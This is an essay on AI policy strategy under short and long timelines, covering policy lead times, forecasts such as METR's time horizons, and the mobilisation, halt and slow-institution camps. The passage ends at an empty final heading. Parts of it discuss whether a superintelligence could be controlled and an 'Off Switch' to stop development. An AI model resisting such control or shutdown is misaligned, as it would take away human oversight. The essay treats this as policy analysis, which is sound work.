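# AI policy strategy under short and long timelines

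## Why arrival dates matter for AI policy

AI policy consists of the laws, orders, agreements and public institutions through which governments try to shape how companies build AI and how people use it. Most arguments about it concern content, such as what developers must disclose, which chips a country may sell abroad, and who pays when a system does harm. Timing gets less attention, though it can determine whether a policy has any effect. A policy can come too late, like a law that takes six years to pass when the technology appears in three, or expire too early, like a three-year order when the technology appears in thirteen.

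The problem is greater for AI than for most technologies because informed people disagree widely about when the most powerful systems will arrive. Some forecasters expect them in 2027 or 2028, while others think dates around the middle of the century are most likely. Governments have to choose their policy tools before anyone knows which forecasts are right.

*Transformative AI* means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. A *timeline* is a belief about when it will arrive. People often give a single year, but a set of probabilities over dates represents their uncertainty more honestly. It also makes some disagreements look smaller, because two very uncertain people whose central guesses are two years apart will give nearly the same odds for most particular dates. People with *short timelines* expect transformative AI within about five years,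 and people with *long timelines* expect it to be more than ten years away. One person can reasonably put some probability on each, and some on the years between.

A *policy lever* is any tool a government can use to influence AI, such as a statute, a president's order to federal agencies, a rule that requires a licence to export AI chips, a treaty, or a public institute that tests new models.

### Lead time and useful life

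A policy lever's *lead time* (L) runs from the start of work on it to its first real effect. Its *useful life* (D) is how long it then keeps working before technology or politics makes it ineffective. A lever that a government starts work on at time s therefore works from s + L to s + L + D, and it helps only if that span overlaps the years around AI's arrival. The years before arrival matter because rules on testing or security have to apply before a dangerous system exists, and the years after matter because much of the disruption comes then.

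Suppose a government starts work on four policy levers in January 2027. "Around arrival" means the arrival year, the year before and the year after. The lead times and useful lives in this table are illustrative round numbers, and those of real laws and treaties vary widely.

| Lever | Lead time | Useful life | Works | If AI arrives in 2029 | If AI arrives in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | 3 months | 3 years | April 2027 to April 2030 | In force | Expired |
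| Export rule | 1 year | 5 years | January 2028 to January 2033 | In force | Expired |
| Statute | 5 years | 15 years | January 2032 to January 2047 | Late | In force |
| Treaty | 8 years | 25 years | January 2035 to January 2060 | Late | In force |

If arrival is in 2029, the statute and the treaty take effect too late, one year and four years respectively after the period around arrival has ended. If arrival is in 2040, both are in force, but the order and the export rule are no longer effective, for example because a later president has revoked the order and the target country has learned to make its own chips.

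Lateness and expiry call for different remedies. To be in force at date A, a lever must start at a time s that satisfies A − L − D ≤ s ≤ A − L. For arrival at the start of 2040, a president could sign an executive order at any time between October 2036 and October 2039, so the expiry of the 2027 order does little harm, provided that a future president still has the power and the will to issue another. The export rule is harder to revive, because a second rule would not undo a rival's chip industry. For the statute to be in force at the start of 2029, work on it had to begin by January 2024, and for the treaty by January 2021. Those dates have passed, so the only remedy left is to shorten the lead time.

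If someone assigns a 40% probability to arrival in 2029 and 60% to arrival in 2040, the order or the export rule covers the 40% case, and the statute or the treaty covers the 60% case. Adding the export rule to the order may strengthen the policy but covers no new date, whereas combining the order with the statute covers both dates. Uncertainty about arrival is therefore a reason to mix quick measures with durable ones, as far as staff, money and political attention allow.

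The arithmetic is crude because it treats a policy lever as either on or off, but chip controls lose effectiveness gradually and companies often prepare for a law before it applies to them. It also leaves out how much good a lever does while it works. Lead times can shrink in a crisis, and a few levers, such as an agreed pause in development, might change the arrival date.

### Why not start everything now

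Governments have a reason not to start work on every AI policy lever at once. David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Aston, explained the drawback of acting early in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", a line quoted in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025). By the time regulators can see the need, businesses and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. This problem is called the *Collingridge dilemma*.

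Both dangers, acting too soon and waiting too long, have some support in evidence from AI and related fields. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review essay on the global governance of AI, illustrates the first with early attempts to regulate cyber activities, some of which overreached. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) illustrates the second with the example of a flaw in a widely used automated stock-trading tool. Regulators may have to intervene with little information, before the losses have fully appeared, because the same intervention may no longer work by the time they have the whole picture.

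The dilemma suggests that a rule's lead time (L) and useful life (D) both depend on when lawmakers start writing it. If they start early, the rule is more likely to fit the wrong technology, which shortens its useful life. If they start late, people who already depend on the technology organise against the rule, which lengthens its lead time.

The *pacing problem* is separate from Collingridge's dilemma, although writers often mention the two together. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes it as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Under Collingridge's dilemma, lawmakers might not know what to put in a law even if they could pass it overnight. Once they do know, drafting, bargaining and setting up an enforcement body still take years, which is the pacing problem.

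The EU's AI Act may show that a law can be both slow and premature. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* observes that the Act took more than three years to pass while AI advanced with increasing speed. It also warns that the Act risks being premature, because it could lock institutions into a path that does not match how AI develops. However, the think tank argues from scenarios it wrote with rapid change in mind, and its warning that faster progress could make rules obsolete within months is a conjecture, not an observation of how long rules stay useful.

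Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* notes that he favoured acting early through mechanisms that adapt to new evidence. The value of this approach depends on how much time there is to adapt.

### Where expectations stood in late 2026

The most closely watched measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR hires skilled people to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI models on the same tasks and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to how long the task takes people. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which its chance of success is 50%. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.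 The best public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At that rate, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold in three years, which is less time than the EU took to pass the AI Act.

AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting) gave much later dates in a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, uses an exacting definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The system must be on sale, and it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most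 of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures by that 80% gives about a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though this is rough because it combines one median with another.

These two pictures differ in large part because they measure different things. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives three reasons why even an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, the human times are for someone new to the project, and an experienced employee would get more done in eight hours. Second, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ greatly between fields. Third, the tasks are tidy, with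 success criteria that a program can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR added some untidy tasks to its November update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

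The panel's own answers support this, because the same people gave near dates for software and distant ones for all desk work. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when a model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Even these dates look cautious. Both groups expected the 80% horizon to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from there, it would pass eight hours in about five months. That is some reason to suspect that the panel's longer-range dates are also too late, though a miss on software is weaker evidence about nursing management or contract negotiation.

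In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time matters more for policy, since at the current pace a factor of 2.3 amounts to only about four months of growth.

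A more damaging objection is that benchmarks may overstate AI's performance in real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, horizons in real work would lag the extrapolation by about five doublings, or a year and a half, which is too short to give much support to long timelines. But Naam found that the gap widened between June and October 2026, and if it keeps widening, the lag has no obvious limit.

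Differences in definition do not fully explain why forecasts differ. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027*, uses a standard that is in most respects higher than the panel's: AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. Yet its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave such AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The main evidence was a METR estimate, published after the panel had answered, that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, largely because AI was doing more of the work. The key question is whether that speed-up will lead to further speed-ups. Less than three months before the update, the most aggressive of the group's own model-based forecasts had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven acceleration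 that large by November. A miss of that size is a reason to take the new evidence seriously, but also to be cautious about relying on the group's modelling.

Transformative AI could arrive well before AGI, because AI could remake an economy without beating professionals at every office job. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 24% chance to an effect on the scale of agriculture and a further 11% to one on the scale of the rise of humans. Together, these give transformative AI roughly a one in three chance by 2040, even though the panel's median date for AGI is 2050. On these figures, neither column of the table above is safe to ignore, and a government that plans only for 2029 or only for 2040 is disregarding much informed opinion.

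People who accept that much still disagree about what to do first. Some want governments to use their existing legal powers immediately, since anything slower may come too late. Others would build institutions slowly, through legislation, standards and treaties, because they think durable rules need knowledge and consent that take time to develop. A third group, whose strategy is called radical optionality, would hold off on heavy regulation and spend a lot now on governments' ability to regulate later.

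## The case for acting at once

People who want governments to act immediately argue that transformative AI may arrive within a few years, while major laws and treaties usually take longer than that to have any effect. They would therefore focus on measures that can work within months, such as executive orders, company commitments, tighter security around AI models, and agreements among a few firms or states.

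Even a one-in-five chance that advanced AI will arrive by 2030 might be enough to justify acting at once, because policies that take years to work would come too late if it did.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to implement, according to *The Scramble* (2026), an essay on how the United States and China might reach an emergency deal on AI. Its author expects the real decisions on AI to resemble the Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days and incomplete information. Governments would then have to use whatever they already had, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records, to check each other's compliance. The essay therefore recommends preparing a rough interim deal now and leaving more elaborate verification technology until the deal has given governments time to build it.

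It is less clear that governments have policy options that would work within months. In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), the AI Futures Project defines "pacing" as controlling when companies develop AI above a given level of capability. The group thinks the US government could require it today "with essentially no further preparation and little setup time", though that depends on how broadly existing law can be applied. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models (the most capable at a given time). That shows how quickly an executive can act. But the administration had not specified its criteria, and a company that cannot release a model may still be able to use it for its own research.

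### The argument in 2022, and what happened next

In late 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, some people working on AI risk estimated a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI arrived before 2030. They thought the US government would act only with strong public support, which would probably take more than seven years to win. They advised concentrating on AI companies, since fewer than fifteen had a realistic chance of building AGI that soon and persuading a few senior researchers could change how a company behaved.

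Political attention came sooner than they expected. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that safety was already a leading concern for many policymakers in 2023. The EU then passed its AI Act, and by August 2026 three US states had laws requiring frontier developers to have safety frameworks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Even the AI Futures Project, which forecasts some of the shortest timelines, wrote in 2025 that the EU's code of practice for frontier AI had made the world better prepared for AGI, but that only the United States could complete that preparation.

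However, proponents of the 2022 forecast took a "strong" effect to mean something like forcing companies to isolate their best models from the internet during training. A duty to have a safety framework falls well short of that. Political attention also proved reversible. According to CSIS, the federal government went on to oppose state regulation of frontier AI. In September 2026, Semafor reported growing support for a bipartisan Senate bill on catastrophic risks, but the sponsors had not yet published a text. The forecast therefore holds up fairly well for legislation but looks worse for national policy as a whole, because the White House was blocking releases while Congress was still considering bills.

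The same people argued that short timelines justify higher-variance strategies, meaning those with a wider spread of good and bad outcomes. For example, a funder might wait for better founders before backing an important new organisation if it had ten years, but should probably back adequate founders now if it had only five.

Critics replied that such bets look good mainly to people who are overconfident about when AI will arrive. Suppose a bold policy brings a gain of G if AI arrives early, which has probability p, and a loss of C if AI arrives late. The policy is worthwhile only if pG > (1 − p)C. The gain must be more than one and a half times the loss when p is 40%, and more than nine times the loss when p is 10%.

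The critics also raised the *unilateralist's curse*, in which the most optimistic of many groups decides for everyone because each can act alone. If an irreversible action would do harm, and five organisations each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging it beneficial, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Groups can avoid this by consulting one another and deferring to the majority, but people in a hurry tend not to.

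Defenders of the 2022 argument answered that large funders should hedge across many dates, while individuals and small organisations have to pick a year and plan for it. This seems reasonable for choosing a job or a research project, but it is a poor answer for irreversible actions, because the unilateralist's curse arises when small groups each decide alone.

Other critics doubted the advice to concentrate on companies, arguing that firms rarely adopt costly safeguards unless a state makes them. Later events lend this some support. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter to the US government calling for tools to pace automated AI development.

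### How faster research shortens the time to respond

Even a short delay may do more harm than expected if AI speeds up its own development. The Centre for Future Generations points out that leading companies already use their models to debug code, design experiments and fine-tune other models, so each improvement can hasten the next. It cites estimates that the computing power used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, while algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year. Together, these amount to 12- to 15-fold growth a year, which would compound to between 1,700- and 3,400-fold if it continued for three years. These figures measure what goes into AI, though, and are weak evidence of how dangerous the resulting systems are.

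Legislators risk falling behind if AI speeds up research but not lawmaking. If AI doubled the pace of research, the three years it took to pass a law would bring as much change as six years did at the old rate.

The Centre for Future Generations wants more technical experts inside government, rules that officials can revise quickly, and numerical forecasts, all of which take time to build. It does not conclude that governments should rely on emergency orders. Its argument is a good reason to start soon, but it doesn't establish which measures governments should adopt.

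### Mobilise or halt

Two groups that take short timelines seriously want opposite policies. One wants the US government to mobilise and secure a lead over China. The other wants governments to stop frontier AI development before anyone builds *superintelligence*, meaning AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for mobilisation in *Situational Awareness* (2024), which called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He had a financial interest in the subject, having founded an investment firm focused on AGI. *The Project*, an essay in the same series, predicted that some form of government AGI project would be under way by 2027 or 2028. It might take the form of defence contracts or a joint venture, with the leading companies merging more or less voluntarily.

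Aschenbrenner presented this mainly as a prediction, but he also thought it the only sane option. He argued that private companies cannot keep out determined Chinese spies, and that no chief executive should command what would be the most powerful weapon in the world. He conceded that ordinary regulation might be suitable if AI progressed more slowly, but said that managing AI that automates its own research would be "more like fighting a war". If the government is bound to step in eventually, he argued, it should do so early enough to secure the labs and prepare its officials.

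Aschenbrenner wanted work to begin with security. *Lock Down the Labs* distinguishes between algorithmic secrets (the technical insights behind new models) and model weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model). Companies could start protecting the secrets at once by vetting and closely monitoring the few dozen people who need to know the details of each breakthrough. Protecting weights from a determined state would require new hardware and new data centre designs, which he thought would probably take many years. He wanted to start immediately for that reason, and because he believed a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety work, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

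One of the most urgent measures on the list, securing frontier AI against hostile states, is also slow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group that is drawing up a technical roadmap for it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, one of the group's leaders said the group aimed to give US companies the option of top-level security within three years, which is about as long as the AI Act took to pass.

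Mobilisation has been slower than Aschenbrenner hoped, though the idea has won some official support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026), which compares the essays with events up to May 2026, found that most of the technological forecasts were on track while most of the political proposals were not. The companies had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and export controls had loosened. Some of Aschenbrenner's deadlines have yet to pass, but the record so far suggests that short timelines do not by themselves make governments act quickly.

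The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, makes the main case for an early halt. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) wrote that AI smarter than the smartest people might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s. They proposed building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development worldwide, and then halting development at some point. MIRI repeated this recommendation in a 2026 *Summary*.

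The two camps disagree most about whether the winner of a race could control the superintelligence it built. Aschenbrenner thought a secure lead would give the United States a fair chance of doing so. MIRI's researchers think nobody can reliably control a superintelligence with current methods, so an American one could be as deadly as a Chinese one. If they are right, a lead is useful only for negotiating a stop or working out how to control such a system before building it.

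*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what a halt would involve. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), a count of the arithmetic used in training. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The coalition would also need to restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power.

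Their case against waiting has three main parts. First, nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so a government that waits for clear evidence may see it only after the model exists. Second, once a dangerous model exists, governments must control everyone who can run it as well as new training. Third, delay makes cheating easier to hide, because AI chips spread and the computing power needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, if a dangerous capability took 10²⁶ FLOP to train in 2027, it would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2032, which is below the proposed ban's threshold.

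A halt by one country would not last long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. *The Scramble* gives a longer estimate of 10 to 14 months, partly because Chinese developers would no longer have new American models to learn from.

Neither camp has published a strict first-year programme, but both have said where they would begin.

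| | Mobilisation (Aschenbrenner) | Early halt (MIRI) |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Protect algorithmic secrets and start work on securing weights against states | Improve security and share important developments with officials in confidence |
| US government | Brief key officials and prepare a merged national lab | Set up a team to assess models and start tracking AI chips |
| Other countries | Begin forming a coalition of democracies | Open hotlines with China and seek a joint declaration on responsible AI |
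| Eventual aim | Reach superintelligence first, then stop its spread | Ban dangerous training until it can proceed safely |

The two camps agree more on first steps than on eventual aims. Both want better security at AI companies and a better-informed government, which would be useful whichever camp is right about control. They disagree about whether officials should treat China as a rival to beat or as a partner in any agreement.

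The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* calls for a verified US–Chinese slowdown that would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries would keep developing AI, but slowly and in the open, sharing everything except their model weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Axios that it was worth recommending even if its audience would probably not listen.

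### What each camp would regret if AI arrived late

Suppose the United States mobilises in 2027 and transformative AI doesn't arrive until 2040. The government would have merged competing companies and restricted researchers' freedom more than a decade early. Much of the first wave of computing equipment would be obsolete before it was needed. China could start a rival project in response and continue it after the forecast proved wrong, leaving both countries in an arms race. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under a US national project as high, though they oppose such a project. Aschenbrenner's own concession about regulation is more telling, because it implies that the government could have used less drastic means if AI developed more slowly. He would have less reason to regret the security work, since trade secrets are worth protecting on any timeline and gradual tightening disrupts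 research less than a sudden crackdown.

Supporters of a halt would have different regrets if dangerous systems turned out to be thirteen years away, because the world would bear the halt's drawbacks for years before it prevented anything. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and create some openings for authoritarian abuse. People could keep using existing models, but the ban on new training would start at less compute than it took to train some models already on the market in 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP).

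*The Scramble* now calls on governments to prepare for a slowdown, but considers it good that nobody paused AI between 2022 and 2025. It argues that AI did more good than harm in those years, and that researchers gained experience with advanced systems that may help them make later ones safe. Scher and colleagues would reply that governments can lift a halt but cannot undo a catastrophe. That is a serious argument, particularly for anyone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more. But a halt might be harder to lift than this reply suggests, because one of the conditions they propose for lifting it is a record of solving AI safety problems over several years. If a successful halt came too early, people would also lack the evidence to tell, because they would not see when dangerous AI would otherwise have arrived.

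Governments would have less to regret if they built the Off Switch but did not use it yet. They would still have to pay for chip tracking and inspections, but they could keep allowing new models while evidence accumulated. The weakness of this compromise is that they might wait too long to use the switch.

The forecasts are too unstable to set the date for an irreversible step. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 in February and the end of 2029 by August. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved his median for a related milestone, the full automation of software engineering at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. It is sensible to revise forecasts as new evidence arrives, and a government can tighten or relax security as the dates move,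 but it cannot so easily split up an industry it has merged or restart a field it has shut down.

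## The case for building institutions slowly

Aschenbrenner and MIRI both assume that AI will change the world soon after somebody builds a powerful enough version. People who would rather build institutions slowly tend to doubt this. The best-known statement of their view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton. They call AI "normal", though not minor, because they think it will probably spread over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that governments can manage it mostly with familiar tools.

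Their timelines are long in an unusual sense, because they think society will take decades to change even if companies build very capable systems soon. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) even agreed that AGI is in one sense already here, because existing models could transform the economy over a couple of decades without getting any better.

### Why adoption could take decades

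Narayanan and Kapoor divide technological change into stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns the methods into products. *Diffusion* is the spread of those products through society, as firms reorganise their work and legislatures change laws. A breakthrough in invention does little for the economy until innovation and diffusion follow.

Innovation is slow wherever AI has to learn from the real world. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars could collect better data, but the process took over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

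Diffusion can take even longer. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Even software engineering, which has adopted AI unusually fast, has bottlenecks. Narayanan estimated that coding and debugging were only about a third of the job. The rest includes tasks like working out what customers need and testing the result. If AI made coding ten times as fast and changed nothing else, 30 hours of work would take 21, and each engineer would produce about 1.4 times as much. Instant coding would raise that only to 1.5 times.

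The economic data so far fit this account. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old, but the journalist Derek Thompson accepted the same general picture in May 2026 in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, even though he disagreed with Narayanan and Kapoor about AI's dangers. According to their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), Thompson relied on average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

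However, these data would look much the same in the early years of a faster change. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor's top policy goal is *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their example is phishing. They would place the main defences at the receiving end, in email filters, safer browsers and staff training, because a model that helps write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish a marketer from a fraudster. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic biology and track dangerous materials. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI.

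Their programme has four parts, and they are open about which one could backfire.

| Kind of measure | Examples | If superintelligence arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting democratic foundations | Support for a free press and fair labour markets | Would still help |
| Building knowledge and capacity | Research funding, technical experts in government, transparency duties | Would still help |
| Direct defences | Early warning systems, accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers | Would still help |
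| Spreading AI and its oversight more widely | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one | Could make it harder to control |

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer a variety of regulators, ideally with some competition between them, to a single agency. They point to self-driving cars, which federal, state and local officials oversaw with fairly light rules and the threat of revoking licences. Cruise, which had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Technical standards and inspections can also discourage companies from competing by cutting corners, although standards are slow to write. Liability makes companies pay after something goes wrong, but Narayanan and Kapoor concede that it works less well when nobody can prove what caused the harm and may deter useful products.

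They oppose *non-proliferation*, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences to build it or bans on open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). They argue that the knowledge is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so controls would have to become steadily harsher to keep working. Controls would also leave more people dependent on the same few models and exposed to the same flaws, much as computer worms spread widely in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows.

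Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about emergency measures. They call an intervention "extraordinary" to the extent that it restricts people before harm has occurred, burdens companies that are not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. In one of their examples, the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out every quick measure. They think testing models before release, for instance, could give defenders time to prepare.

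Narayanan and Kapoor also reject calculations that multiply the size of a catastrophe by its probability, because nobody has the similar past events or the precise model needed to derive that probability. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their own assumptions prove wrong. That is a good rule for choosing among policies, but governments still have to forecast, because a plan to build resilience over twenty years assumes that they have that long.

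### Early rules are often wrong and hard to undo

Another argument for patience, which holds however quickly AI spreads, is that early rules may fit the wrong technology and can be difficult to correct. This argument develops one side of Collingridge's dilemma. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) cites the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which made manufacturers of digital audio recorders limit the copying of copies and pay royalties on their machines. The Act became mostly obsolete almost as soon as it had passed, because people started copying music on personal computers, which it did not cover.

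Their other example, nuclear power, involves much greater harm. They think overregulation arguably made reactors uncompetitive, and that the resulting air pollution has probably caused hundreds of thousands of early deaths. But the rules in this case were too strict more than too early, and the cause of nuclear power's decline is debatable. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute it to a public backlash over safety. If they are right, lighter rules alone might not have prevented it.

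Early rules can also lock in categories that later make little sense. For example, a law might label all AI in insurance "high-risk", even though one insurer uses it to decide claims and another to read scanned forms. The two Princeton researchers do not conclude that governments should leave AI alone. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

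Some rules for young industries have worked well. In 2000 the ESIGN Act gave electronic signatures legal force in the United States, which helped online commerce grow. In 2016 clear federal rules for small drones led to a rapid rise in registrations. A few cases on each side can't show how often early rules fail, but they suggest that clarifying the law for a product people already use is safer than guessing how they will use the next one.

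Someone can accept this argument whether they expect transformative AI in 2029 or 2060. Winter and Bullock accept it and think transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. The date does affect how much a government gains by waiting to write detailed rules. With twenty years it can watch the technology develop first, but with three it may learn little before it needs the rules.

Adam Thierer, a libertarian writer, wants less government involvement whatever the timeline. Winter and Bullock describe his approach, which he calls *permissionless innovation*, as one in which governments would enforce existing laws and help industry regulate itself through voluntary standards, but do little else. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to do much more, including mandating transparency and spending public money on defences. Winter and Bullock object that Thierer's position depends on the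 unstated assumption that AI will remain fairly modest. Almost nobody thinks private individuals should be free to buy nuclear weapons, and transformative AI might have military uses of comparable importance.

### What the advances of 2026 changed

The claims that have weakened are mostly about capabilities. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) said that the AI community was "nowhere close" to *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems make themselves or their successors better at making further improvements. By May 2026, Anthropic was reporting that its Claude models had written 80% of the code it merged. According to Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its earlier rate and attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance.

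That evidence has limits. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey, concluded that existing studies had not yet established reliably accelerating self-improvement. Still, "nowhere close" now looks too strong.

Narayanan's view of creativity has also aged badly, and much faster. In July 2026 he said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" in which great scientists connect apparently unrelated fields. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and AI had disproved an 80-year-old Erdős conjecture in May. De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* lists a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in September, hundreds of other solutions in October, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis,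 perhaps the most famous problem in mathematics, in November. A week before the Riemann proof, forecasters had expected it in 2035, according to a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Narayanan could answer that a computer can check a proof, and that he had said AI was much better at tasks with checkable answers. This would be a better defense of his forecast about jobs than of his claim about creativity. In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Häggström (2026) complains that the standard for creativity keeps changing. Within a week of the news, a fellow researcher told him that AI could not be creative because it had never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis.

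AI's record on open-ended work gives Narayanan more support. His team found that over roughly two years, AI agents became dramatically more accurate but only five or ten percentage points more reliable. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by frontier agents. But those results came from two case studies the team published in August, before the autumn's strongest models came out.

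The claims about diffusion have held up much better. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not reorganise a hospital or shorten the trials for a new medical treatment, which Narayanan says often take 10 to 15 years. He and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they expected AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, so a new breakthrough should not count against their view.

If neither breakthroughs nor disappointing models count as evidence, what would? According to *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Narayanan told Cotra, an AI researcher, that it would be "a big shift" if a general-purpose assistant could send emails and book flights well enough, straight out of the box, that people wanted to use it. Recursive self-improvement might also count. In 2025 he and Kapoor applied their thesis even to a world with self-improving AI, but conceded in a footnote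 that they were more likely to be wrong if such AI arrived. By July 2026 Narayanan was saying that the framework held "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement.

AI companies are a partial exception to slow diffusion. They can adopt their own tools without waiting for clinical trials or for customers to change their habits. If METR is right that Anthropic's progress has doubled, mostly because of AI, AI research has already exceeded the 1.5-fold limit that Narayanan's breakdown of software work would imply. The comparison is loose because progress in AI is not the same as output per engineer, but it suggests that bottlenecks are weakest in the AI industry, where a speed-up matters most.

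### What early arrival would cost

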